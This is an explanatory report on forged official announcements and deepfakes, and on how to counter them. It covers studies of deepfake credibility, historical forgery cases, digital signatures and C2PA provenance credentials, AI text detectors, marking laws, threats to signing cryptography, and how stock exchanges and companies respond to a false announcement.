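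For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger hired an actor and worked with deepfake companies to produce videos of political scandals that never happened. They showed Americans the same false story as either video, audio or text. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation* reports that the video deceived 42% of people, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The videos lowered opinions of their target, Senator Elizabeth Warren, only slightly more than the other formats did, and about as much as an ordinary attack advertisement.

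In a second task, participants had to separate real news videos from fake ones. Those with high digital literacy did better, but those who knew more about politics did not. Participants often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

These results concern domestic political scandals and deepfakes made with the technology of around 2020, so they may understate what current tools can do. More than 40% of people also believed the false text, so a forger who can get a sentence onto a trusted channel may gain little by adding a deepfake video.

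The channel a threat arrives through may matter less than one would expect. *Cheap Tweets* (Harris and Lin-Greenberg, 2024) reports survey experiments with foreign policy experts in the United States, India and Singapore, and with the American public. The experiments generally found no significant difference in credibility between a leader's threats on social media and those in press releases. The threats in the scenarios were genuine, but if experts take a threatening tweet as seriously as a formal statement, a forger can choose whichever is easier to fake, usually the tweet.

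Rejecting a genuine message as fake can do as much harm in a war as believing a forged one. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the war in Sudan, describes people who rejected truthful material because they thought it was a deepfake. The study attributes this mainly to motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits what one already believes. Someone who expects an attack could dismiss a genuine denial in the same way.

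### Does false information make people want to escalate?

There seems to be no published experiment in which one group of decision-makers in a simulated crisis received a forged statement attributed to their rival and a comparison group did not. The closest is a NATO exercise run with Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. Experienced planners received accurate intelligence reports about the fictional region of Valkenvania, along with one fabricated news video. They repeatedly relied on the video over the reports and ordered military action because of it.

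Reality Defender calls the results unequivocal, but it does not report the number of participants or describe a comparison group. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the planners would have attacked after reading the same false story as text, or after receiving no false story. People in an exercise may also assume that the organisers included a dramatic video for them to act on. Biometric Update, a trade publication, repeated the company's conclusions in February 2026 without adding independent evidence.

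Research on the general public is more extensive, though less direct. *Conspiracy theories can significantly influence public support for war* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a large international study in which people who believed conspiracy theories about a foreign government tended to be more willing to support military aggression and less concerned about the enemy's civilians. These findings may not apply to forged announcements, which can be exposed within hours, while conspiracy theories build up over years.

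Distance from events also affects how well people recognize false claims. *Seeing is disbelieving* combined surveys in Iraq with records of the air campaign against the Islamic State group, and found that people who lived close to the fighting were better at recognizing false claims about it. They had the means to check and a strong reason to. The Vahidi quotation fits this pattern. It succeeded in Delhi, Jerusalem and Washington, where few people could check what an Iranian general had told the Iranian press.

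### Pretext or cause?

One view of these cases is that forgeries mostly give already hostile people an excuse. The other is that forgeries are themselves dangerous when leaders have little time and few ways to reach each other. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that AI-made falsehoods raise the risk of nuclear escalation by overloading analysts and shortening the time for decisions. According to Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, Erin Dumbacher made a similar argument in Foreign Affairs about deepfakes and automated early-warning systems.

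The last column below is a judgement about each case, and the least certain part.

| Case | Time until a denial | What probably depended on the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Zardari, 2008 | Within about a day, through Washington | The alert that weekend, or at least its timing |
| AWD News story, 2016 | A day after Asif's tweet | One tweet |
| Qatar News Agency, 2017 | Almost none | The date and public defence of the blockade, perhaps |
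| Zelensky video, 2022 | Very short | Nothing visible |
| Cloned Rubio voice, 2025 | About two weeks until the warning cable | Nothing known |
| Vahidi quotation, 2026 | Days | A line in a speech, some broadcasts and posts |

Lack of time doesn't explain the outcomes in the table very well. The most serious one, the blockade, followed a forgery that Qatar denied immediately and that its neighbours had 12 days to investigate. Pakistan avoided a war even though it had only one night.

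The recipient's aims seem to matter more. Zardari was trying to calm things down when he mistook a fake threat for a real one, and learning the truth was enough to make him stop preparing for war. He is the one clear example of a leader whom a forgery led to act against his own aims. The Gulf governments had quarrels with Qatar that no correction about the emir's remarks would have settled. So the forgery seems to have been mostly a pretext in Qatar and mostly a cause in Pakistan. Time and open channels are valuable to a leader like Zardari but nearly useless against a government that prefers the false version.

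A pretext still has some value, because governments have to justify a blockade to allies and a forged quotation gives them something to cite. Nobody can measure how much longer the Gulf states would have waited without the forged quotation. The evidence is also skewed because all six forgeries were exposed, and historians would treat an undetected forgery as a real message.

A forged report that a rival had broken an agreement to slow AI could mislead a developer or give it an excuse. A developer that wanted to keep the agreement would be in Zardari's position, and checking with the rival or a trusted third party might be enough to undo the damage. A developer that was already looking for a way out could use the report as the Gulf states used the emir's remarks, and ignore the denial. AI developers have no warplanes to put on alert, their employees often know each other, and restarting a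 training run takes longer than launching a patrol. But they have no obvious equivalent of Condoleezza Rice, whom Pakistan's leaders could ring because she already had a line to both sides and wanted to prevent a war. The AI agreement most like these cases is the undocumented understanding between the United States and China on military AI, because those two governments already distrust each other.

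## Can signatures and provenance labels prove that a statement is genuine?

The 2008 hoaxer is thought to have phoned four offices. Two of them checked who was calling, and he got no further with them. People can make a similar check on a written statement if the speaker has attached a digital signature, which is a code computed from the message with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a successful check shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly that text. The reader still has to know whose key it is, and a signature protects only the people who check it.

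### Signing and checking a press release

Suppose OpenAI wants to announce that it is extending a pause on one of its models, in a form that readers can check. The steps are:

1. OpenAI's software generates a secret key and a matching public key. The company keeps the secret key in a device that can sign with it but from which nobody can copy it, and publishes the public key.
2. Once the text is final, the software reduces it to a number of fixed length called a hash. One changed comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to write a second text with the same one.
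3. The software uses the secret key to compute a signature from the hash, and OpenAI publishes the signature with the release.
4. A reader's software computes the hash of the text it has received and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

RSA, the encryption method in November's rumour, can also produce signatures. Suppose OpenAI picks two small secret primes, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, along with the number 3. Its secret key is 27, because 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. If the hash of the release is 8, OpenAI computes 8²⁷, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 2, as the signature. A reader cubes the signature and gets 8, which matches the hash.

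If a forger alters the release and its hash becomes 17, the old signature no longer fits, because 2³ is still 8. To make a new one the forger needs the number 27, and the known way to find it is to split 55 into 5 and 11. That is easy for 55, but not for the numbers in real keys, which are hundreds of digits long. (Real systems also pad the hash with extra digits before signing.)

A forger can also generate a pair of keys, call them OpenAI's and sign a false release with them, and the signature check will succeed. The reader therefore needs another reason to believe that the public key belongs to OpenAI, usually a certificate. This is a short file in which a company called a certificate authority links a key to a name and signs the link with its own key. The reader's software can check the authority's signature because its maker installed a list of authorities' public keys in advance. The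 reader is trusting that the authority checked the applicant and that the software maker chose careful authorities.

Many certificate authorities check only that the applicant controls a domain name, so someone who registers a domain one letter away from openai.com can get a genuine certificate for it. The software will report a valid signature from the wrong organisation. OpenAI could publish its own key instead, but if the key is on the same website as the release, an intruder can replace both. It would be safer to publish the key early and in several places, so that newsrooms and rival developers already have a copy when the first urgent announcement arrives.

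A message with a valid signature can still mislead. Somebody could repost a signed announcement of a pause months after the pause had ended, so the signed text has to include its date. A headline or quoted sentence has no signature of its own, and a reader has to find the full release to check it. A developer that had secretly restarted training could also sign a statement that it hadn't. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes the point that signed claims can be false about labels on media. A valid signature ties the label to a key and shows that nobody has altered the label since, but it doesn't certify that the label is true.

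### Email and websites

Many organisations' mail servers already sign messages automatically. Under a standard called DKIM, the server adds a signature to each outgoing email, and the receiving server checks it with a public key listed in the Domain Name System, the internet's address book. A second standard, SPF, lets a domain's owner list the servers allowed to send its mail. A third, DMARC, lets the owner ask other servers to reject a message if neither check matches the address that the reader sees. A company that sets up all three largely stops outsiders from sending mail from its exact address.

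A forger can get around email authentication by using an address that resembles the real one. On 22 November 2016 a hoaxer emailed newsrooms a false release about accounting irregularities at the French construction company Vinci, from a domain similar to the company's. Bloomberg published headlines from it, and Vinci's shares fell by about 18% before recovering most of the loss. The French markets regulator, the AMF, later fined Bloomberg €5 million, which a court reduced. Email authentication could not have exposed the hoax, because the message did come from the domain in its address. The person who impersonated Marco Rubio on Signal did not even need a similar domain, because the email address on the account was only a display name.

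DKIM signatures can authenticate leaked emails, although they were not designed for that. Anyone who has a leaked email with its signature intact can check that the sender's server sent it, and journalists have authenticated leaked political emails this way. If a laboratory broke an AI agreement by resuming a paused training run, a leak revealing this would not carry a press office signature, but a leaked internal email might carry one from the mail server, which a forger could not fake.

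On the web, a browser checks a site's certificate before it displays the page. The NSA and NIST, the US standards agency, both display a banner explaining that .gov addresses belong to official US government organisations and that the lock icon indicates a secure connection. The certificate check protects a visitor who reaches the site directly, but it covers only the connection, not the statement, so it leaves the visitor with nothing a colleague could check later. A screenshot of the page doesn't solve this, because a fake page could produce the same image.

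All of these checks also depend on the Domain Name System returning correct answers. The DNSSEC standard adds signatures to those answers, and US agencies had until December 2009 to adopt it. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that NIST's scans still find unsigned federal domains nearly seventeen years later.

### Official accounts

Social media accounts have badges instead of certificates, and a badge's reliability depends on how well the platform checks identity. The false Eli Lilly account of 2022 had a badge because its owner bought one. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because users could buy the blue badge without the company meaningfully checking who they were. Bluesky, a smaller rival, lets an organisation use its own web domain as its account name, and a forger can't use the exact same name without controlling the domain.

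On 2 April 2013, three weeks before hackers took over the Associated Press account, the SEC addressed the related question of which accounts count as official. Reed Hastings, the chief executive of Netflix, had written on his personal Facebook page that Netflix customers had watched more than a billion hours of video in a month. The SEC decided not to take action, and explained in its report that companies may announce important information on social media if they have told investors beforehand which accounts they will use. Companies often do this by listing their channels on their websites and in filings.

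Such a list is a good defence against impersonation, since a reader can see that the lookalike account isn't on it. It covers companies with publicly traded shares, which since November include Anthropic but not OpenAI. A privately held developer could publish a list anyway.

A list of official accounts gives no protection when one of those accounts is hijacked. The defence is to make the login harder to steal, usually by requiring a second proof of identity besides the password. When intruders took over the SEC's X account in January 2024, that second step had been off since July 2023, when staff asked X to disable it because they had trouble logging in.

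Unlike better logins, signatures can help even after an intruder gets into a company's social media account. If the company keeps its signing key on a separate device, the intruder can post but can't sign. Followers will notice the missing signature only if the company normally signs its posts. If the intruder steals the key as well, the false statement passes every check until the company withdraws the key.

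### Newswires and regulatory filings

A newswire could check signatures more easily than the public could. It would record each client's public key at the start of the contract and refuse any release without a matching signature. It would have rejected the emailed Emulex release if it had already held a key for Emulex or its public relations firm. But the newswire would still have to verify each new client's identity, which EQS failed to do in 2023 with the false OpenAI investor. To do that, someone has to call the company on a number found independently of the application.

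Newswires also have to protect their own systems. In 2015 the SEC charged 32 defendants over a scheme in which hackers stole more than 100,000 unpublished press releases from newswires over about five years, so that traders could act on them early. The hackers wanted genuine news and had no reason to add false stories. An intruder who could also publish releases could have done more damage than Jakob.

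US companies file their official reports through EDGAR, a system run by the SEC. For years, the people filing for a company shared a set of codes. Anyone who had the codes could file, and the SEC couldn't tell which person had done it. Since September 2025, a reform called EDGAR Next has required each person to log in with an individual account and a second proof of identity. A company must normally appoint at least two administrators, who decide who may file for it and confirm the list every year.

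These rules make it harder to hijack a real company's filing account, but they do less to stop a forger who opens an account for an invented company. In May 2015, a filing in the name of "PTG Capital Partners", which did not exist, offered $18.75 a share for the cosmetics company Avon, nearly three times the market price. Avon's shares jumped by as much as 20%. According to the SEC, the man behind the filing had obtained filing access with a false application. Personal logins would have identified the filer only if someone had checked the application properly.

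### Content Credentials from camera to screen

A press release has a single author, but a recording, such as a company's video of its chief executive announcing a pause, passes through several people's hands. Content Credentials, an open standard from a coalition called C2PA, handle this by attaching a chain of signed records to the file.

A camera that supports the C2PA standard contains a secret key and a certificate. When the crew finishes recording, the camera computes a hash of the footage, writes a record of the device and often the time and place, and signs the record together with the hash. The signed record is called a manifest. An independent service can add a signed timestamp.

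An editor then cuts the opening seconds and adds a logo. Supporting software keeps the camera's manifest and adds its own signed manifest, which lists the changes and contains a hash of the edited file. If the editor uses an AI tool to alter the picture, the software should record that too. heise online's *Photo news* shows an Adobe example picture of penguins in a desert, in which viewers can trace the mixture of real photograph and AI processing.

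When someone opens the video, a website or checking tool verifies each signature, compares the certificates with a list of approved signers and recomputes the hash to make sure the file hasn't changed. If all the checks pass, it may display a small "Cr" icon that opens the file's history.

The viewer has to trust that the camera maker protected its key, the editing software recorded every change, C2PA chose its approved signers well and the website did its checks. For an announcement, the company's own signature on the finished file would be more useful than the camera's, because the viewer mostly wants to know whether the company issued the video. The camera's signature doesn't show this, since a genuine camera can film an actor or a screen playing a deepfake.

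### How the credentials fare in practice

Most viewers never see the credentials, because websites remove them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight large social platforms, and all eight stripped the credentials from the file, according to its article (copied in the AI Incident Database). Only YouTube added a warning, which it put in a description attached to the clip.

A March 2026 study by Indicator, a publication about online deception, found similar gaps in labelling. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's version of the C2PA data but missed Google's. Users can also remove the credentials by accident. The Decoder found that a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept them when a user clicked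 the download button but lost them when the user right-clicked and chose "Save as". A screenshot removes them too, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* adds that a forger can paste the "Cr" icon onto a picture.

The best-known failure of the signatures themselves began in August 2025, when Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera. A photographer, Adam Horshack, found a flaw and eventually got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. However, PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the available verification tools did not check for invalidated certificates by default. When Horshack made them do so, they rejected the image.

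*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, months later, Adobe's inspection tool still accepted the signature on an image from Horshack's camera, while another tool marked it invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The C2PA specifications make checking for revocation optional to protect privacy, since the check can reveal what someone is viewing.

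If someone stole a company's signing key, some tools would keep approving the forger's announcements for months, even if the company revoked its certificate within minutes.

Golaszewski and colleagues found several other weaknesses:

- They replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and checking tools displayed the altered date without a warning. Someone could use this to pass off an old announcement as new.
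- They changed the recorded location of a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, because that part of the file lies outside the signature's protection.
- An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Its certificate had expired.
- C2PA certifies products largely on the makers' own reports, without examining their source code.

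They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. One of them, Neal Krawetz, has designed a competing system, so he isn't a neutral judge. But Horshack found the Nikon flaw independently, and anyone can repeat the test with the expired file. They also acknowledge that version 2.3 of the specifications and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Buchanan (2026) goes further in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, arguing that signatures from Android phone cameras can be forged in a way that the phones' makers cannot realistically fix.

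These findings concern how C2PA uses signatures, and Golaszewski and colleagues consider the underlying cryptography sound. A company that signs a plain text file avoids most of these weaknesses, because the file has no editing history to preserve and the company can put the date in the text.

### Who signs, and what a missing signature is worth

Large companies including Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have endorsed C2PA. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July. But membership is a poor measure of use, and there seems to be no published figure for the share of online images, videos or press releases that reach readers with valid credentials in 2026.

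The US Government Publishing Office digitally signs its electronic copies of laws, and the European Union signs the electronic edition of its Official Journal. Governments are less likely to sign statements made in a hurry. In February 2024 an adviser to President Biden said the White House was working on ways to verify its communications cryptographically, but there is no public evidence that it did. The Trump administration published the September accord and its December timetable on social media.

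No leading AI developer appears to sign its announcements. Developers use signatures and marks to identify their models' output. OpenAI, for example, offers a public tool that checks image and audio files for signals that its products generated them. The tool doesn't accept text and can't help determine whether OpenAI issued a statement.

As long as few genuine statements carry signatures, readers can conclude almost nothing from a missing signature. If a reader is 90% sure that a statement comes from OpenAI and then notices that it has no signature, the reader should become only slightly less sure, even if forgers can't sign as OpenAI.

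| Share of OpenAI's genuine statements that it signs | Reader's confidence in an unsigned one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |

The odds that a statement is genuine start at 9 to 1. If it is unsigned, we multiply those odds by the share of genuine statements that OpenAI leaves unsigned. Signing half of the genuine statements therefore hardly helps, and about half of the benefit comes from signing the last tenth. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about media in general. To deter people from removing credentials, a checker would have to treat missing credentials as suspicious, which would require credentials on all content, synthetic or not.

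Getting a handful of companies and two governments to sign everything they publish about a pacing agreement would be much easier than getting everyone who posts pictures online to sign them. The agreement could require any statement about suspending or ending it to carry a signature that the other parties can check with a key they already hold. They could then immediately reject a forged withdrawal notice from a lookalike or hijacked account. This rule would not help against a fake leak or rumour that a party was cheating, because a party that really was cheating would not sign a statement saying so.

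A computer can verify a signature in less than a thousandth of a second, so a trading program could check one before placing an order without losing its place in the queue. The AI forecasting systems that accepted false articles under trusted publishers' names could run the same check. But these programs would need the right keys and a rule to ignore unsigned company news. A program that followed the rule would miss genuine news from companies that don't sign, so traders have little reason to adopt it until most companies sign their announcements.

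Broadcasters have begun to treat credentials as a way to prove that footage is real. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, describes this shift using Ukraine's public broadcaster as an example and notes that Japanese broadcasters can't yet carry the credentials in their broadcast signal.

### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, such as slight changes to pixels or a statistical preference for certain words. It survives many of the changes that remove attached credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests putting a pointer to the credentials in a watermark, so that people can still find them after a website has stripped them. It also says that keeping the watermarking method private makes it more secure but harder for the public to check.

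For announcements, the larger difficulty is that a reader wants to know whether Anthropic issued a statement, and a watermark or detector can at best show whether software generated it. Jakob wrote the fake Emulex release without AI. An Anthropic employee might draft a genuine release with Claude, and a reader who treated a watermark as a sign of forgery could reject it. Masnick, of the technology site Techdirt, wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic had added watermarks to AI-generated text, and objected that such a mark does not distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones.

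Detectors that guess from the content, without relying on a deliberate mark, also make many errors. In 2023 OpenAI's text detector caught 26% of AI-written samples and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. At those rates a flag is only about 2.9 times as likely on AI-written text as on human text, so it should raise a reader's suspicion from 10% to about 24%. General chatbots are poor substitutes. The Decoder reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of the Sora videos. Grok, xAI's chatbot, mistook one AI video for a report from a programme called "Sora News".

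No single remedy covers every forgery, as this comparison shows.

| Forgery | Check that could expose it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike social media account | Published list of official accounts | Screenshots that hide the account's name |
| Email from a company's exact address | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Mail from a similar domain |
| False release sent to a newswire | Client's signature, or a call to a known number | A forger who signs up as a new client |
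| Hijacked official account | Signature made with a separately stored key | Anything, if the company doesn't normally sign |
| False regulatory filing | Personal logins under EDGAR Next | A sham company with its own account |
| Cloned voice on the telephone | Ringing back on a known number | Calls to staff who skip the procedure |
| Fake video of an executive | Company's signature on every genuine video | Almost anything, while genuine videos are unsigned |
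| Fake leaked email | DKIM signature on the original | Photographs and chat screenshots |
| Statement signed with a stolen key | Revocation of the certificate | Fakes shown in tools that don't check for revocation |

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have concentrated on marking AI-generated content. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to add machine-detectable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them. People who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks, but in May 2026 negotiators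 for the Parliament and member states agreed on 2 December 2026 instead.

A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Its drafts asked providers to combine signed metadata with watermarks because no single method is reliable enough. Masnick attributes Anthropic's text watermark to these rules.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Since 2 August 2026, seven months later than first planned, providers with more than a million monthly users have had to build hidden disclosures into what their systems generate and offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it. That rule targets the behaviour The Washington Post observed, but platforms may still not show labels they fail to recognise, and Pinterest failed to recognise Google's.

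A forger could avoid all of this by typing a false press release by hand, which leaves no AI output to mark, or by generating a voice with freely available software and leaving out the watermark. Neither law requires a company or a government to sign its own statements. If marking becomes common on honest AI content, some readers may mistake an unmarked fake for a real recording.

WITNESS, a human rights group that supports transparency rules, worries that credentials could expose anonymous sources. In a scenario Masnick quotes, a filmmaker enters her name, email address and country while installing C2PA-enabled software, then anonymously sends reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. This risk matters little to a company's press office, which wants readers to know who is speaking, but it could affect employees who might reveal that their laboratory had broken a pause. A rule that made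 people ignore unsigned material would silence those employees.

### If forgers could break the signatures

Digital signatures rely on the same kinds of mathematics as much of today's encryption, so anyone who could break a company's RSA key could sign as that company. The attacker would need only the public key, which is meant to be shared. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had recovered working signing keys from two public keys for the HAWK signature method, within hours and on a single server. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation and that no system in use was affected.

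On 2 December, the NSA (2026) asked operators of US national security systems to list everything that depends on public-key algorithms, including digital signatures and the checks that devices run on their own firmware. Some devices can't change how they verify firmware, so a camera or computer sold today may be stuck with a weak method.

The NSA cited findings by AI companies but did not name the affected methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. These curves allow short, fast signatures and are common on the web, and the C2PA specifications permit them. Valsorda relies on the advisory's list of methods to look for, which covers the smaller curves by exclusion but leaves out RSA. Hurst thinks this evidence is weaker, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred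 larger curves and long RSA keys. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), also suspects an attack on some curves. He thinks the continued approval of RSA suggests that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that officials did not say anyone had broken current encryption.

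If Valsorda is right, signatures are harder to repair than encryption. Two parties who upgrade their connection protect everything they send from then on, but a company that adopts a new signing key gains little while readers' software still accepts the old one, because a forger can attack the old key instead. Valsorda writes that authentication is secure only when no vulnerable "anchors" remain. Hurst makes the same point about certificate authorities. A forger who can sign as an old authority can issue false certificates that will work on all devices that still trust it, even if they also trust its replacement.

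Replacing encryption is more urgent than replacing signatures in one respect, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them years later, while signatures cannot be forged until the cryptography is broken. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* directs federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption keys by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures a year later. But a break would also weaken old signed documents. A 2026 signature on an agreement between two governments would be weak evidence in 2036 if anyone could by then forge one on a different text.

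NIST lists the main signature types in use today among the methods that a large quantum computer could break (Regenscheid, 2026). EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* reports that in October the agency confirmed its timetable for retiring them. The NSA recommends replacing them with ML-DSA, which has longer signatures. A 64-byte signature on a common 256-bit curve would fit in a short social media post, but the largest version of ML-DSA needs about 4,600 bytes, so a post would have to link to a signed page instead.

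ML-DSA belongs to the family of methods that Anthropic's lattice research examined. Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to speed up their planned move to them. Bellovin sees little immediate practical relevance in the lattice result because the attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe.

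A practical attack on a company's signing key would leave the company worse off than a hijacked account would. The company could no longer point to a missing signature as evidence of forgery, and a denial signed with the same key would be no more credible than the forged statement. Until it had replaced the key and persuaded others to reject the old one, it would have to deny the statement by other means, such as a press conference or a call to someone who already knew the speaker.

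## How can a false announcement be contained once it is out?

As long as AI developers don't sign their announcements, a forged one can reach traders and rivals with nothing to mark it as false. The harm it does depends on how soon somebody notices the forgery, how soon the supposed speaker disowns it, and what platforms, news agencies and stock exchanges do in the meantime.

### The first hour

The organization named in a false announcement may be among the last to hear of it. Emulex's forged press release appeared on a newswire before the working day began at the company's base in California. The Associated Press denied the false tweet about the White House within five minutes, partly because many people in its newsroom follow its account. An AI developer could shorten the delay by watching newswires and social media for statements in its name, and by giving exchanges and news agencies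 a phone number that somebody answers at night.

The denial has to come through a channel the forger doesn't control. The SEC's chair denied the false bitcoin post from his own account before staff could correct it from the agency's account.

Platforms can suspend a hijacked account, as Twitter did with the Associated Press's, but screenshots and reposts of the false announcement stay up. Attaching the denial to every copy would help more, though the platform first has to decide whose denial to believe.

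A news agency can reach the people who acted on its false alert by sending a correction to the same subscribers. On 7 April 2025, however, Reuters withdrew its false tariff alert almost two hours after the White House's denial became public. A trading program may need the withdrawal itself, because it could treat a separate story in which an official disputes the claim as one more opinion.

### Price bands and trading halts

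An exchange can't tell whether a headline is true, but it can stop trading while people find out. For individual shares, US rules forbid trades outside a price band. The band extends a fixed percentage above and below the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, according to the SEC order in the Federal Register (2024). Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* lists the percentage as 5% for the first tier of shares, mostly those of large companies, and 10% for most others. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands.

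Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $200, so that trades can take place only between $190 and $210. False news breaks, and soon the cheapest shares on offer cost $190. If buyers don't take all of those shares within 15 seconds and the sellers don't withdraw them, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The LULD Plan, which governs these price limits, lets the exchange extend the pause by another five minutes. Trading then restarts with an auction.

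Because the average follows the price down, the bands catch sudden falls better than steady ones. If trades come evenly and the price falls at a constant rate, the five-minute average lags the price by about two and a half minutes. A large company's shares could therefore lose nearly 2% a minute without a pause. IBM's 13% fall in February could have happened over a day without triggering a pause.

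A fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close can trigger a market-wide trading halt, but a rise cannot. According to NYSE's *MWCB FAQ*, a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm stops trading for at least 15 minutes. A 20% fall closes the market for the day.

The table applies today's rules to the eight best-documented cases. The prices for Emulex and Audience are rough estimates that assume a 10% band.

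| Case | Would trading stop under today's US rules? |
|---|---|
| Emulex, 2000 | Yes, at about $94 after a sudden fall or $86 after a steady one; the actual low was $43 |
| Audience, 2013 | Yes, at about $11; the actual low was $8.87 |
| Sarepta, 2013 | Probably, if the 16% fall took less than about four minutes |
| White House tweet, 2013 | No, a 1% fall is far from 7% |
| Eli Lilly, 2022 | No, it fell about 4%, and not suddenly |
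| Pentagon image, 2023 | No, the index fell 0.3% |
| Bitcoin funds, 2024 | No, the rules don't cover bitcoin |
| Tariff headline, 2025 | No market-wide halt for a rise, though single shares might have paused |

A trading pause might not have stopped Emulex's collapse, because each restart sets a new price band around the new price. But if every restart had begun at the price where trading stopped, the shares would have taken eight pauses, or 40 minutes, to fall to $43. The company told Nasdaq the truth 16 minutes after the fall began, well before that point. The outcome might have been worse than this estimate, since the auction that restarts trading can settle well below the last price.

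Five minutes is also little time to disown a forgery. Even the real Muddy Waters, which responded quickly, took 11 minutes to disown the Audience tweets. In a news halt, the exchange stops trading in a company's shares while the company clarifies something, as Nasdaq did with Emulex. A halt works better against forgeries because it has no price threshold or fixed length.

News halts would work poorly for a forged statement from OpenAI, because the shares that fell would be those of its investors and suppliers, and those companies couldn't say whether the statement was real.

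### Nights, weekends and crypto

The price bands apply only from 9:30 am to 4 pm, according to the exam-preparation site CertFuel. Intruders made the false bitcoin post at 4:11 pm, so the bands would not have protected people trading shares in response to it either. Futures on share indexes do have a price limit at night. NBC Miami describes a sell-off in which futures on the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, briefly hit their 7% limit before rebounding.

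A forged announcement published over a weekend would affect share prices when the market opened on Monday. If a share opens 7% down, its price band is set around that opening price, so the fall does not pause trading. This is tolerable if people have had the weekend to expose the forgery, but not if the forger publishes ten minutes before the opening.

Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies trade all week on many venues, and no common rule halts them all at once. If one venue suspends trading, the price can still move on the others. A false claim about broken encryption, released on a Sunday, would reach these markets first. Weekend share trading, which Robinhood hopes to start early next year, would give a forger a similar opening unless exchanges extend some form of halt to it.

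### When silence does harm

Sarepta's silence cost its shareholders little once the share price had stopped falling, because traders worked out for themselves that the tweets were false. Silence does more harm when only the company concerned knows the truth, as with a report that a developer has secretly restarted a paused model. A company in that position may still have reasons to keep quiet.

Embargoes and disclosure law can both limit how an organisation responds to a false announcement. An embargo is a promise to co-authors, a journal or a government to publish nothing before an agreed time. Under disclosure law, a listed American company can usually ignore a rumour, but whatever it says must not mislead investors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that investors could sue a company for publicly denying merger talks that were under way, if the talks were important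 enough. Lawyers therefore prefer "no comment". Companies preparing to sell shares to the public face tighter limits on what they can say.

The third reason is fear of confirming other rumours. If a company denies nine false rumours and says nothing about the tenth, people will conclude that the tenth is true. Many companies avoid this by commenting on none.

That policy makes sense for rumours, but a company can disown a forgery without saying whether its contents are true. A minimal denial might read:

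> The statement published in our name at 10:05 this morning did not come from us. We publish all announcements on our newsroom page. We are not commenting on the subject of the false statement.

The time in the notice identifies the forgery, and the newsroom page gives readers somewhere to check. The last sentence keeps the embargo and stops investors from reading the denial as a claim about the facts. The company would have to publish this notice after every serious forgery, including accurate ones, because otherwise readers would take a missing notice as confirmation.

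After a notice disowning a forged announcement, a rival still doesn't know whether the developer has restarted its model. But the forgery no longer counts as evidence of a restart, so the rival trusts the developer about as much as it did before. That should be enough to preserve their agreement if it was already holding. Such a notice wouldn't have helped with the RSA rumour, because there was no forged statement to disown.

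### How governments confirm each other's messages

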